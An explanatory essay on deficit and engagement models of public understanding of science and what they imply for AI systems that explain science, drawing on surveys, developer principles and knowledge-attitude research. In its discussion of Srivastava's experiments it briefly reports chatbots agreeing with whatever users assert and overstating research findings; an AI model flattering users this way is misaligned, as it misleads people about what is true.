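# Which model of public understanding of science should guide AI systems that explain science?

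## What are the rival models of public understanding of science?

"Public understanding of science" refers to both a field of research and a campaign. The researchers study what people without scientific training know about science, think of it and do with it. The campaigners try to improve that understanding through schools, museums, newspapers, broadcasting and talks by scientists, and in Britain they have been organised since the mid-1980s. For forty years the two groups have argued about what explaining science to the public should achieve. The deficit model is the view that people doubt science because they lack knowledge of it, and that supplying the knowledge will remove the doubt. The engagement model is the view that science communication should be a two-way exchange in which the public's knowledge, questions and values count.

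The debate over these models developed around museums, press offices and government consultations, but it now applies to software too. People ask general AI assistants and AI search tools about science. When such a tool answers a layperson's science question, it is an AI explainer, and its designers have to decide what a good answer should do for the person who asked.

### Measuring a deficit

Complaints about public indifference to science are much older than the campaign. Brossard and Lewenstein (2010), in *A Critical Appraisal of Models of Public Understanding of Science*, date them to at least the mid-nineteenth century, when scientists already wanted more respect for scientific ways of thinking and more money for research. In the 1970s American survey researchers began to measure the problem. The most influential of them, Jon D. Miller, proposed a definition of "scientific literacy"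 in 1983. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007, a different Miller), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (PUS stands for public understanding of science), list its four parts. A scientifically literate person knows basic textbook facts, understands methods such as experimental design and reasoning with probabilities, appreciates the good that science has done, and rejects superstitions such as astrology.

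Interviewers tested factual knowledge with a quiz. They read out short statements, such as "electrons are smaller than atoms", and respondents answered "true", "false" or "don't know", scoring a point for each correct answer. By the measures that Brossard and Lewenstein cite, about 5% of Americans counted as scientifically literate, and in 2002 only one in ten could define a molecule. Bauer and colleagues object that a single quiz item means little by itself, but journalists and speechmakers repeated the results for single items.

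Meanwhile, in 1983, Britain's national academy of science, the Royal Society, appointed a group to study the matter. The geneticist Walter Bodmer led it, and the broadcaster David Attenborough was a member. Its 1985 report, *The Public Understanding of Science*, is usually known as the Bodmer report. The group argued that workers, managers and investors who were hostile or indifferent to science weakened the nation's industry. It also argued that people needed to understand science to weigh rival claims about acid rain and nuclear power and to make private decisions about diet, smoking and vaccination, and that those who knew no science missed part of their culture. The group concluded that scientists should regard talking to the public as a duty.

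The evidence for a crisis was weaker than the tone suggests. Nearly all the surveys of adults that the group could find measured attitudes rather than understanding, and they showed that the public was interested in science and cautiously in favour of it. The testimony that understanding was inadequate was unanimous, but it came almost entirely from people who worked in or around science.

### Critics give the model a name

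Later writers often treat the Bodmer report as the founding statement of the deficit model. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) was surprised to find hardly any endorsement of that model in the report. Bodmer's Royal Society group expected better understanding to improve public decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". The group also counted the methods and limits of science as part of understanding it. Nerlich is right about those passages, but others fit the label better. The group attributed the public's demand for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power stations largely to ignorance of comparative risks. This is clearly deficit reasoning, because it explains people's objections by their lack of knowledge.

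The name "deficit model" came from an opponent of the model. Nerlich traces it to the sociologist Brian Wynne of Lancaster University, who wrote in a 1993 footnote that he had first used it in a draft paper for a Lancaster workshop in May 1988. Wynne's own account is the only evidence for this. A reader of Nerlich's essay has suggested that the phrase goes back to Wynne's 1982 book on a nuclear inquiry, which would make it older but still his. The workshop was part of a research programme that the Bodmer report had helped to bring about. The physicist John Ziman, another early user of the phrase, had been a member of Bodmer's group, and by 1991 he was writing that "a simple deficit model" could not explain what the programme's researchers had found.

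The deficit model first appeared in the literature as a description of what other people supposedly believed, and Nerlich could find no systematic study of scientists behind it. Studies of scientists and communicators make it hard to accept entirely the conclusion some readers drew from her essay, that the model was a straw man. Brossard and Lewenstein classified 76 educational projects that the US Department of Energy funded alongside the Human Genome Project, and about three-quarters fitted the deficit model. Wang, in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication using Ludwik Fleck's theory*, cites a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 84% of whom thought the public's lack of knowledge was a major problem for science. Owens, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy*,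 interviewed 22 people who work on fusion power in the United States. The interviewees valued public engagement and wanted to take part, but they still saw it largely as conveying information.

None of this proves that scientists hold the full doctrine. A scientist can think public ignorance is a problem, and give talks to reduce it, without expecting them to turn sceptics into supporters.

### The turn to engagement

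By the early 1990s critics had several complaints, some stronger than others. After decades of effort, survey scores had barely moved. The quiz questions also lacked context. Brossard and Lewenstein ask when a non-scientist needs the definition of DNA, and they point to towns with polluted water, where people with little schooling quickly mastered highly technical material because they needed it. Miller's definition also made appreciation of science part of literacy, so a well-informed opponent could not count as literate. This was a flaw because researchers need surveys to find out whether knowledge and approval go together, and should not settle the question by definition.

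Wynne argued that the deficit model increases the public distrust it is meant to reduce. Scientists who assume the public is ignorant do not trust it, the public notices and trusts them less, and the scientists take the next survey as confirmation of their view. His best-known example, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, is the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom government scientists advised after the Chernobyl accident.

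Politics gave the critics an opportunity. Lord Jenkin, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into science and society, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) that the inquiry was prompted by the dispute over genetically modified crops, BSE ("mad cow disease"), and the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell had meant to sink at sea. His committee published *Science and Society* in 2000. Its two specialist advisers were Wynne and, from the other side of the academic quarrel, John Durant, a leading figure in the British surveys.

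A year later Jenkin summed up the findings for the House of Lords (2001). The public had a large appetite for popular science but doubted what scientists told it, which the committee called "a crisis of trust". The committee wanted one-way "public understanding of science" to give way to "a new mood of dialogue". Jenkin read aloud a passage explaining that when people react badly to an expert's statement, officials may conclude that they are against science, when what they resent is that someone has reduced a wider public issue to its scientific part and excluded their other concerns. Ministers accepted almost all of the 26 recommendations. The UK government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, had already called the deficit model "less relevant today" in a joint report in 2000, and looked forward to an engagement model.

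The deficit model persisted alongside engagement. In *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, Trench doubts that any large-scale shift took place and argues that the two models can coexist. Bauer and colleagues describe a history in which some kind of deficit remains through every change in thinking: the public first lacked knowledge, then the right attitude, and from the 1990s trust, although by then critics had found deficits in the experts as well. Twenty years after the Lords inquiry, experts complained to Research Professional News that institutions were still ignoring its recommendations (*Twenty years after influential Lords report*).

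### Four models

Researchers commonly use a typology of four models. A division into two camps is too coarse for most purposes. Lewenstein first set out the typology in *Models of public communication of science and technology* (2003). He and Brossard developed it in a later chapter, where they treat each model as a way of deciding what the problem is, how to measure it and what to do about it.

In the **deficit model**, the problem is that people lack scientific knowledge, and experts supply it. Success means that people know more, as shown by higher test scores, along with better decisions and often more support for science.

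The **contextual model** is based on the observation that people interpret information through their experience, culture and circumstances, so a message that suits one audience can fail with another. Under this model, communication succeeds when a particular group, such as patients with a certain disease, quickly learns what matters for its own situation. One project used material on addiction and the brain to teach reading to adults with low literacy, because drugs were a familiar presence in many of their lives. Critics call the contextual model a cleverer version of the deficit model, since experts still decide which responses are appropriate. They also worry that communicators who borrow market research methods may seek "acquiescence" rather than understanding.

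According to the **lay expertise model**, science communication fails mainly because scientists are too sure of themselves and overlook what communities already know. That knowledge can be practical, such as a farmer's knowledge of the local land, or historical. For example, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives many African Americans a real reason to be cautious about medical advice. Under this model, communicators succeed when they acknowledge such knowledge as expertise and build trust between scientists and communities. Critics object that the model can rank local belief above reliable science and that it gives little practical guidance to people who have to explain science.

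The fourth model, which Lewenstein first called the **public participation model**, appears in the later chapter as "public engagement". In this model the problem is political, because scientists and officials make decisions about research and technology without the citizens who will live with the results. The remedies include consensus conferences and citizens' juries, and in the fullest version success means that the public has real authority over policy. In the milder British "dialogue" version, officials seek the public's views without necessarily yielding control. Such exercises reach few people, and critics say that they address politics but do not improve public understanding.

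Real projects do not fit neatly into one model. One of the cases that Brossard and Lewenstein studied was the *Geneletter*, a web newsletter on genetics that began in 1996 and looked like a deficit project because editors chose the topics for readers. But readers also sent the editors more than 800 emails, including one asking for everything they knew about the Human Genome Project, and the editors tried to answer them. A chat box drew only about 200 posts in three years, partly because it kept breaking down. The project's final report concluded that people were eager to get information from the editors but that few wanted to "chat" about genetics, and one of the project's leaders noted that readers asked about cloning and *Jurassic Park* more than about ethics. Explaining science through an AI system is much more like answering those emails than running a citizens' jury, because people bring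 a question when they choose and mostly want an answer.

### Three aims for an AI explainer

An AI system's answer can serve at least three aims. The first, knowledge transfer, is to teach the user more true things about the subject. The second, building judgment, is to make the user better at assessing new claims without help. The third, showing support, is to tell the user how strong the evidence and expert agreement behind a claim are.

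Knowledge transfer belongs to the deficit model, but a designer can reject the model's theory that doubt comes from ignorance and still want users to come away better informed. Someone who asks how vaccines work may have no doubts about them. Nerlich makes a related complaint that scholars, in their hurry to overcome the deficit model, sidelined the ordinary job of giving people access to facts.

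The other two aims respond to a different difficulty, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. People have to rely on other people's expertise for most of what they know, and more schooling does not remove that need. Wang points out that an epidemiologist is a layperson about greenhouse gases. An explainer can respond by helping people judge better for themselves, or by telling them how far they should rely on a given expert claim.

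Both camps share these aims. Bodmer's group, which supposedly founded the deficit model, wanted citizens who could "assess the quality of the evidence" and "sift the plausible from the implausible", and Miller included scientific method in his definition of literacy. Wynne also wanted people to understand more than facts, including what he called the "body language" of science, roughly how its institutions work and behave. Competent outsiders, laypeople who cannot assess the science itself but can tell which sources deserve belief, need that kind of knowledge.

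Reporting how well supported a claim is is just as hard to match to a single model. The classical deficit model treats facts as convincing on their own, so it gives no reason to add how strong the support for them is. Advocates of lay expertise, who find scientists too certain, should welcome an open account of the uncertainties. They have less reason to like a bare report that experts agree, because that is also one-way communication and conveys only the experts' authority.

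### One question, four answers

Suppose that a user asks an AI explainer: "Is genetically modified food safe to eat?" Here are four invented answers. All of them rest on the same broad position, the one that science academies and food regulators generally take, so that only the aim varies. With knowledge transfer as the aim, the user might read this:

> Yes. Genetic modification means changing an organism's DNA directly, for instance by adding a gene that helps maize resist an insect. You eat DNA in every meal, and your gut breaks down the DNA of a modified plant like any other. Safety depends on what the new gene makes the plant produce, because a new protein could in principle be toxic or cause an allergy. Assessors look for that before a crop goes on sale. The modified foods on the market are as safe to eat as ordinary ones.

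The user learns the conclusion and the mechanism behind it, and stops believing the common idea that altered DNA is itself a poison. But the user doesn't learn how people know this. Someone who has read the opposite on another site now has two bare assertions and no way to choose between them.

An explainer that aimed at building judgment would spend its words differently:

> "Genetically modified" describes how someone made a plant, not what is in it, so no single test can show that all such foods are safe or unsafe. It helps to ask which crop was modified, what was changed, and what it is being compared with. If a study reports harm, it also helps to ask how many animals the researchers used, whether a similar group ate the unmodified crop, and whether anyone else got the same result. A careful review of all the studies counts for more than one alarming experiment. You can use the same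 questions when you read other food headlines.

These questions apply to other foods and other scares too, unlike facts about maize. But the user's question is still unanswered, which is a problem for someone standing in a supermarket. The advice also assumes that a layperson who has learned to ask about control groups can use the answer. Someone who learns only half the lesson may find a reason to dismiss any study, including the good ones.

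Showing support leads to something like this:

> Yes, the foods now on sale are very probably safe. Science academies and food regulators that have reviewed the research broadly agree that these foods carry no more risk than ordinary ones. The evidence is mostly chemical comparisons, animal feeding studies, and years of wide consumption with no known pattern of harm. There have been few long controlled trials in people, so although researchers have found no sign of extra risk, they haven't proved that the risk is zero. The finding doesn't cover new crops that nobody has assessed.

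Now the user knows how far they can rely on the claim and what it doesn't cover. But they have learned almost nothing about genetics, and their confidence in the claim depends entirely on trusting academies and regulators, the kind of trust that BSE had damaged. They must also trust the AI explainer to have described expert opinion correctly.

An answer in the spirit of engagement would treat the question as possibly about more than toxicology:

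> On present evidence, the foods on sale are as safe to eat as any others. People who ask this often have concerns beyond their own health, such as who profits from the seeds, who would pay if something went wrong, what the crops do to farmland, or whether labels let them choose. Scientists can offer evidence on those questions but can't settle them for you. Is one of them behind your question? Do you grow or sell food? If so, you may know things that change which facts are useful.

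This is the lesson of the passage that Jenkin read to the House of Lords. The answer acknowledges concerns about profit, liability and choice without treating them as ignorance. However, it gives only a sentence to the evidence, and a user who simply wanted to know about dinner may find it evasive or resent the suggestion of a hidden motive. Under the participation model it hardly counts as engagement, since no scientist or official hears what the user says next. In Brossard and Lewenstein's terms it is closer to the contextual model, in which the explainer fits the message to the audience.

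A designer could combine these answers, and a long reply might have room for all four, but their advice can conflict. The answer that shows support encourages users to rely on expert agreement, while the one that builds judgment encourages them to inspect the studies themselves. Users who inspect the studies badly may end up rejecting the advice to rely on experts.

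## How do AI systems explain science now, and to whom?

In 2023, few people took science questions to a chatbot. For *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,320 people in seven countries in July and August 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 9% were regular ChatGPT users who looked for science-related information with it. A year later, the share was 19% in new samples. The newest large surveys show that use has kept growing, but they cover chatbot use in general, or for health, rather than for science as a whole.

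### Who asks

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the polling organisation Pew Research Center ran in February. Of those surveyed, 49% said they use chatbots, and about half of those users do so daily. About four in ten of all adults use chatbots to search for information, one of the most common purposes.

More people come across AI explanations without looking for them. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another one in ten weren't sure whether they had. Someone who types a question about fluoride into a search engine may see an AI explanation of the science before one written by a scientist or journalist.

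Pollsters have measured chatbot use for health better than for any other part of science. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June that 34% of US adults had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter had tried to find out what was causing their symptoms. About a fifth had asked about lab results, and slightly more had asked about a doctor's diagnosis or about treatments. About 18% had asked about things they were uncomfortable discussing, and 15% had wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor.

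Other surveys give lower figures. The Pew Research Center reported in April that 22% of Americans said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 that put the share at a quarter. Growth in use may explain some of the difference, but the surveys also asked different questions. A person who once pasted in a blood test result counts as a user in the June survey but might well answer "rarely" in Pew's. The lower figures are probably a better measure of regular use, and the higher one of how many people have tried it.

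Chatbot use varies by age and income. The table gives the percentage of US adults in each group who use chatbots at all (Gottfried and colleagues) and who use them for health (Kikuchi and colleagues).

| Group | Use chatbots at all (February 2026) | Use them for health (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 49 | 34 |
| Ages 18–29 | 66 | 44 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61 | 40 |
| Ages 50–64 | 42 | 32 |
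| Ages 65 and over | 23 | 17 |
| Lower income | 41 | 28 |
| Middle income | 49 | 33 |
| Upper income | 66 | 48 |

Education matters as well. Among Americans with a four-year degree, 44% use chatbots for health, against 23% of those who went no further than high school. Germany has an even steeper gradient. Resch-Esser (2026), in *KI scheint vor allem die Rolle der Übersetzerin zu spielen*, interviewed the staff of the Science Barometer, an annual survey of the German public. They put the share of Germans who use AI for health information at 25%, with 40% among people with a high level of formal education and 16% among those with a low one. (Ronzheimer (2026), in *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026*, gives the overall figure as 28%.)

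This pattern weakens the hope that AI will fill gaps in public knowledge, because older people and people with little schooling, who score lowest on the usual quizzes, are also the least likely to ask chatbots about science. In the seven-country surveys, people who used ChatGPT for science questions in 2024 also came across science news more often than non-users did. So far, chatbots seem to be an extra source for people who already had several. Search summaries may reach more people, though they too have far fewer readers among people over 65.

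HealthDay reports that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't. More than half of users consult the AI before or after seeing a doctor, but some of the others may get no answer except the AI's.

### Use without much trust

People are far more willing to use these systems than to call them accurate. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that in Pew's April results, only 18% of those who get health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate. Nearly half found chatbots very convenient, and more than 40% found the information easy to understand. Yet in June, 47% of chatbot health users told Kikuchi and colleagues that the information was extremely or very helpful, and just 5% said it was of little or no help.

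When interviewers for the German barometer asked why people turn to AI for health information, 67% cited easy access, 63% cited clear explanations and the chance to ask questions, and only 6% cited trustworthiness. For doctors, pharmacists and other medical staff, the figures were 30%, 45% and 41%. Bastian Kremer, who runs the survey, concludes that AI serves mainly as a translator that is always available.

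His reading is persuasive, but the 6% is only the share of people who gave trustworthiness as a reason for using AI, and someone can trust a source well enough but use it because it is convenient. Even for medical staff, whom 73% of Germans consult about health, the figure on the same question was only 41%. There is demand for a translator in any case. Half of Germans find health information hard to understand, according to *Ein gesundes Misstrauen ist angebracht* (2026), an interview with the communication researcher Constanze Rossmann about the same survey.

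A more direct measure comes from Denmark, where people generally trust institutions and science. For *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 514 Danes in August and September 2024. Only 18% agreed that they could trust generative AI, 36% disagreed, and most of the rest chose the middle of the scale. While 41% thought it gives comprehensible information, only 14% called it reliable. *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that private use of generative AI in Denmark rose from just under 33% in October 2023 to almost 62% in December 2025, while trust barely changed.

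Low trust might be good news if it were informed, that is, based on good reasons to think a source reliable, but the Danish data give some grounds to doubt that it is. Agergaard and colleagues modelled how 29 of the survey's variables depend on one another, linking two only where the others could not explain their association. People who thought generative AI reliable were much more likely to believe, wrongly, that it draws only on trustworthy sources. Experience with the tools was not linked to either trust or knowledge, so using ChatGPT didn't seem to teach people when to believe it. The sample was small and the experience questions were crude, so this only hints that users may not learn by themselves how far to rely on an AI explainer.

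Surveys of this kind also measure attitudes toward AI in general. Someone who distrusts AI can still believe a particular paragraph it writes, especially if the paragraph is clear and answers exactly what they asked. Experiments on conversational style suggest that the format alone can make a claim seem more credible.

### The usual answer

A search engine used to return a list of links, and the user chose among them. Nicole Hillebrand, who co-leads a German task force on AI in science communication, tells Resch-Esser (2026), in *KI als Vermittlungsinstanz zwischen Wissenschaft und Öffentlichkeit*, that an AI system selects and weighs the sources itself, then condenses them into a single reply. In her account, the user gets a result sooner but hands over part of the selecting and checking, and a confident, well-phrased reply can convince people when the evidence behind it is less clear.

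AI systems usually answer a science question with a direct statement followed by a short explanation in everyday language, often with an analogy and an offer to say more. Srivastava, a doctoral student in science communication, describes a typical case in *Generative AI in SciComm*. She asked ChatGPT to explain a black hole in simple words, and it compared a black hole to "a super-powerful vacuum cleaner that pulls everything around it in". The explanation fascinated her 12-year-old cousin, who would have found NASA's definition difficult.

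The example shows the appeal of this kind of answer, and also a weakness that Srivastava passes over. Black holes don't suck. If one with the mass of the Sun took the Sun's place, the Earth would go on orbiting it as before, because at that distance the gravity would be the same. The cousin learned something true about light and matter not escaping, and probably something false about everything nearby being drawn in. Nothing in the wording told him which part was the science and which was the picture. (Summaries of research have a related fault, in that chatbots tend to state findings more broadly than the studies allow.)

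Judged by the three aims, the usual answer transfers knowledge, with varying accuracy. It does little to build the user's judgment, because the user doesn't see the comparison of sources that might have exercised it. It can show the support for a claim, and many systems now attach links or mention expert agreement. But ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, which appeared beneath every conversation at the start of 2026, doesn't help the user tell well-supported claims from disputed ones, because it applies equally to the boiling point of water and to a disputed dietary claim.

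AI explanations of science can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, Volk, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) posed as users from different segments of the public and interviewed two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about science, science communication, scientific misconduct and controversial issues. ChatGPT gave every simulated user the scientific consensus on climate change, COVID-19 vaccination and astrology. How far it tailored its replies to the user varied, with clear differences between the two versions.

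That is roughly what an advocate of the contextual model would want, with the same facts fitted to different audiences. The result is reassuring, because a system designed to please users could easily have told doubters that their doubts were sound. But it comes from researchers playing sceptics for a few prompts, and a real sceptic who argues for an hour might get different answers. Both AI models tested are also several generations old. Volk and colleagues also found that ChatGPT portrayed science mainly as the natural sciences and engineering, and generally favourably. A system that portrays science this way will be less helpful with the questions that Brian Wynne thought the public needed to ask, about how scientific institutions work and whose interests they serve.

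### Does the machine follow the deficit model?

Srivastava argues that generative AI often explains science as an expert passing on facts. She says ChatGPT does this by default and shows no preference for dialogue unless the user gives clear instructions. She adds that it cannot adapt to a person's culture or feelings without careful guidance. Her examples come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

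Her evidence is a few conversations and the systems' own accounts of themselves. She told ChatGPT that she had seen it follow the deficit model, and it replied that she was right to notice. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave a similar answer. This is weak support because chatbots tend to agree with what users tell them, and ChatGPT might also have agreed if she had said she had seen it practise dialogue. Models also generate explanations of their own behaviour in the same way as the rest of their output, with no special access to the reasons for it.

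She also describes asking ChatGPT to summarize two novels by R. K. Narayan. It got the names of the main female characters wrong and, when she corrected it, gave different wrong names. She takes this as a sign that the system ignores what users contribute. It seems more likely that ChatGPT lacked accurate information about the novels, since it did change its answer when she objected.

Her better evidence is second-hand. She reports that when Volk and colleagues asked ChatGPT about science communication, it described the field as more than conveying facts but listed only one-way formats, such as storytelling and education. This shows how ChatGPT describes science communication, which may not match how it communicates science.

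The label also fits only in part. In the deficit model, experts decide what the public lacks, but the user of an AI explainer decides this. Someone who asks what a raised creatinine level means has identified the gap without help and may have no doubts about medicine. Most of the health reasons in Pew's list arise from the user's own lab results or diagnosis, as the readers' emails to the *Geneletter* arose from their own curiosity.

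Users can also object to an explanation or ask for one with less jargon, which they can't do with a leaflet or a broadcast. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study of political information by the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, describes a shift in the user's active role from choosing among sources with a search engine to asking follow-up questions with a chatbot. If a farmer objects that the advice doesn't suit upland soil, the chatbot can take that into account in its next reply. The Cumbrian sheep farmers Wynne studied had more trouble getting government scientists to listen to them.

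Srivastava's experiment supports this side of the argument. When she asked ChatGPT, in one sentence, to drop the deficit model and be more inclined to dialogue, it began asking about her views and interests. But hardly anyone outside her field would think of typing that sentence, so most people get the default.

Objecting to an AI system's explanation has limited effect. No scientist hears the objection, and only users who know enough to object can do so. Users also set the frame when they choose the question, so the answers can stay narrow even over a long conversation. The exchange is two-way in form, but whether it counts as engagement depends on what the public can affect through it.

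### What the developers ask for

A model's defaults come from training, and two of the leading developers publish the principles they train towards. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the latest form of OpenAI's principles, the Model Spec. Since October the guidance has followed five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value.

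For science questions this favours knowledge transfer. Someone who asks whether genetically modified food is safe has asked for an answer, and the model should give one. Honesty is also a reason to show how well the evidence supports the answer, because a flat "yes" misleads when the evidence is uncertain. Human agency could justify building the user's judgment, but only up to a point, because a model that responded with a lesson on control groups would override the clearest sign of what the user wanted.

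Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more specific. In 2025 a chapter headed "Seek the truth together" told models to express uncertainty, avoid flattery, keep to the evidence on factual questions and describe the competing views on moral ones. In October OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Decisions such as how much doubt to express in an answer about vaccines, and where, now depend more on the model.

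In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to help people be "smarter and saner" by their own standards, which is close to building their judgment, and to be "calibrated and transparent" about its confidence and reasoning. On contested questions, Claude should offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but Anthropic rules out "false balance" where the evidence is clear. Claude should therefore present several views on the ethics of gene editing but state the age of the Earth plainly.

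Anthropic also accepts epistemic dependence. Its constitution treats reliance on doctors and encyclopedias as healthy when the source is reliable and people's trust responds to that reliability. This is nearly a definition of informed trust, but it is a demanding standard, and the Danish results suggest that users are some way from meeting it.

The two companies' principles overlap a good deal and differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI starts from what the user has asked for, which tends to favour a direct answer. Anthropic puts more weight on how the conversation affects the user's thinking, although it too accepts that someone who wants a task done may not want a lesson. Neither company's principles are evidence of what its models do in a given conversation.

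Both also leave a difficulty in showing how well a claim is supported. To be honest about uncertainty, a model has to report its own confidence, and to convey the strength of expert agreement, it has to report how confident other people are. These usually match. But Anthropic writes that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts, and a capable model might sometimes have good reason to do so. A user who reads "this is probably true" then needs to know whether the model is giving its own view or the experts'.

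## Does knowing more science change people's attitudes to it?

The deficit model predicts that people who know more science will view it more favourably, which surveys can test. It also predicts that teaching people science will improve their view of it, but only experiments can test that. Researchers have run far more surveys than experiments, and both defenders and critics of the model have often treated survey results as if they showed the effect of teaching.

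### A small correlation almost everywhere

The early surveys gave conflicting results. In Britain, for example, people who did well on a science quiz were more positive about science in general but less positive about research on human embryos. To get a firmer answer, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues gathered 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004, for *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008). They reanalysed the raw data instead of averaging published results, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a correlation than studies that don't. Each survey included a true-or-false quiz, either on general science ("lasers work by focusing sound waves") or on biology and genetics, and questions about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good.

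The surveys yielded 499 pairings of a quiz with a set of attitude questions. For each pairing, Allum and colleagues estimated how strongly higher quiz scores went with more favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education. The estimates are standardised coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.08 across all pairings, and 0.14 for those that paired general scientific knowledge with attitudes to science in general.

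Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. The square of 0.14 is about 0.02, so textbook knowledge accounts for only about 2% of the differences in people's general attitudes to science. For the overall average of 0.08, the share is about 0.6%. Both figures are approximate because the coefficients already allow for age, sex and education.

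Squaring a correlation can make the relationship look more trivial than it is, though. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 puts a typical person who scores one standard deviation above the mean on the quiz at about the 56th percentile for favourable attitudes, and a typical person who scores one standard deviation below it at about the 44th. That is a real difference across a whole population, but it is too small to predict any one person's views from their score.

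The relationship also varies little over time or between countries. Allum and colleagues found no trend over the 15 years, and only about a tenth of the variation in their results came from differences between countries. When they added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a global survey from 2018 and found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Critics of the deficit model who say that knowledge has nothing to do with attitudes are therefore wrong too.

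The relationship between knowledge and attitudes depends heavily on the topic. General science knowledge had almost no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food, and a very slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics was more strongly related to attitudes to modified food. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the relevant field matters most for understanding how people form opinions. Their results support this only modestly. Adding up the terms of their model gives a coefficient of about 0.07 between biology knowledge and attitudes to modified food, which amounts to half of 1% of the variation in those attitudes.

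The environmental result also shows that findings depend heavily on what researchers count as a favourable attitude. One statement they used was that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. Someone who knows a lot about the climate might well disagree, and so be counted as less favourable to science.

### Where knowledge goes with division

A correlation near zero can also occur when two groups move in opposite directions. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants also took the standard science quiz and solved 14 mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were slightly less worried about climate change. The correlation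 with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers. If public indifference to climate change came from poor comprehension, the people with the best scores should have been the most worried.

Values made a much larger difference. The researchers call people "hierarchical individualists" if they respect social rank and dislike collective interference in private decisions, and "egalitarian communitarians" if they lean the other way on both. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. As combined scores on the quiz and the maths problems rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap was therefore widest among the people with the highest scores, and the same was true when the researchers asked about nuclear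 power.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can have a large effect on that person's friendships. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may find that colleagues avoid him, and so may a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who reason well are better at finding arguments for what their own group already thinks.

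The researchers didn't test this explanation in the survey, and they present it as provisional. The correlations within each group are also tiny compared with the gap of more than four points between the groups, so knowledge at most slightly widened an existing division. A rating of "how much risk" also depends partly on a person's values, so a low rating doesn't show that the person misunderstands the science.

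In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) examined which topics show this pattern. They used 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large, long-running American survey. The table summarises their results for six topics, counting only relationships that met a strict threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.01).

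| Topic | Political divide | Religious divide | Divide wider among people with more education or science knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | No |

The evidence is stronger in some of these rows than in others. The climate model uses data from only 141 respondents. The stem cell question was about whether the government should fund the research, and knowing more biology doesn't settle that for someone who objects to using embryos. On evolution and the Big Bang, respondents couldn't separate what scientists say from what they themselves believe, so a creationist who knew the science well would appear not to know it.

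Still, the contrast with genetically modified food fits one explanation Drummond and Fischhoff consider, that educated people are more likely to know which side their own community has taken. Americans argued about modified food too, but at the time of the surveys neither political party nor any large religious group had made opinions about it a sign of membership. This explanation doesn't require education to make anyone better at twisting evidence. Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, or whether education causes the division at all.

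The results for trust differed from those for education. On all six topics, people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its findings. On the five topics where the researchers could test it, this held regardless of people's politics, religion or education.

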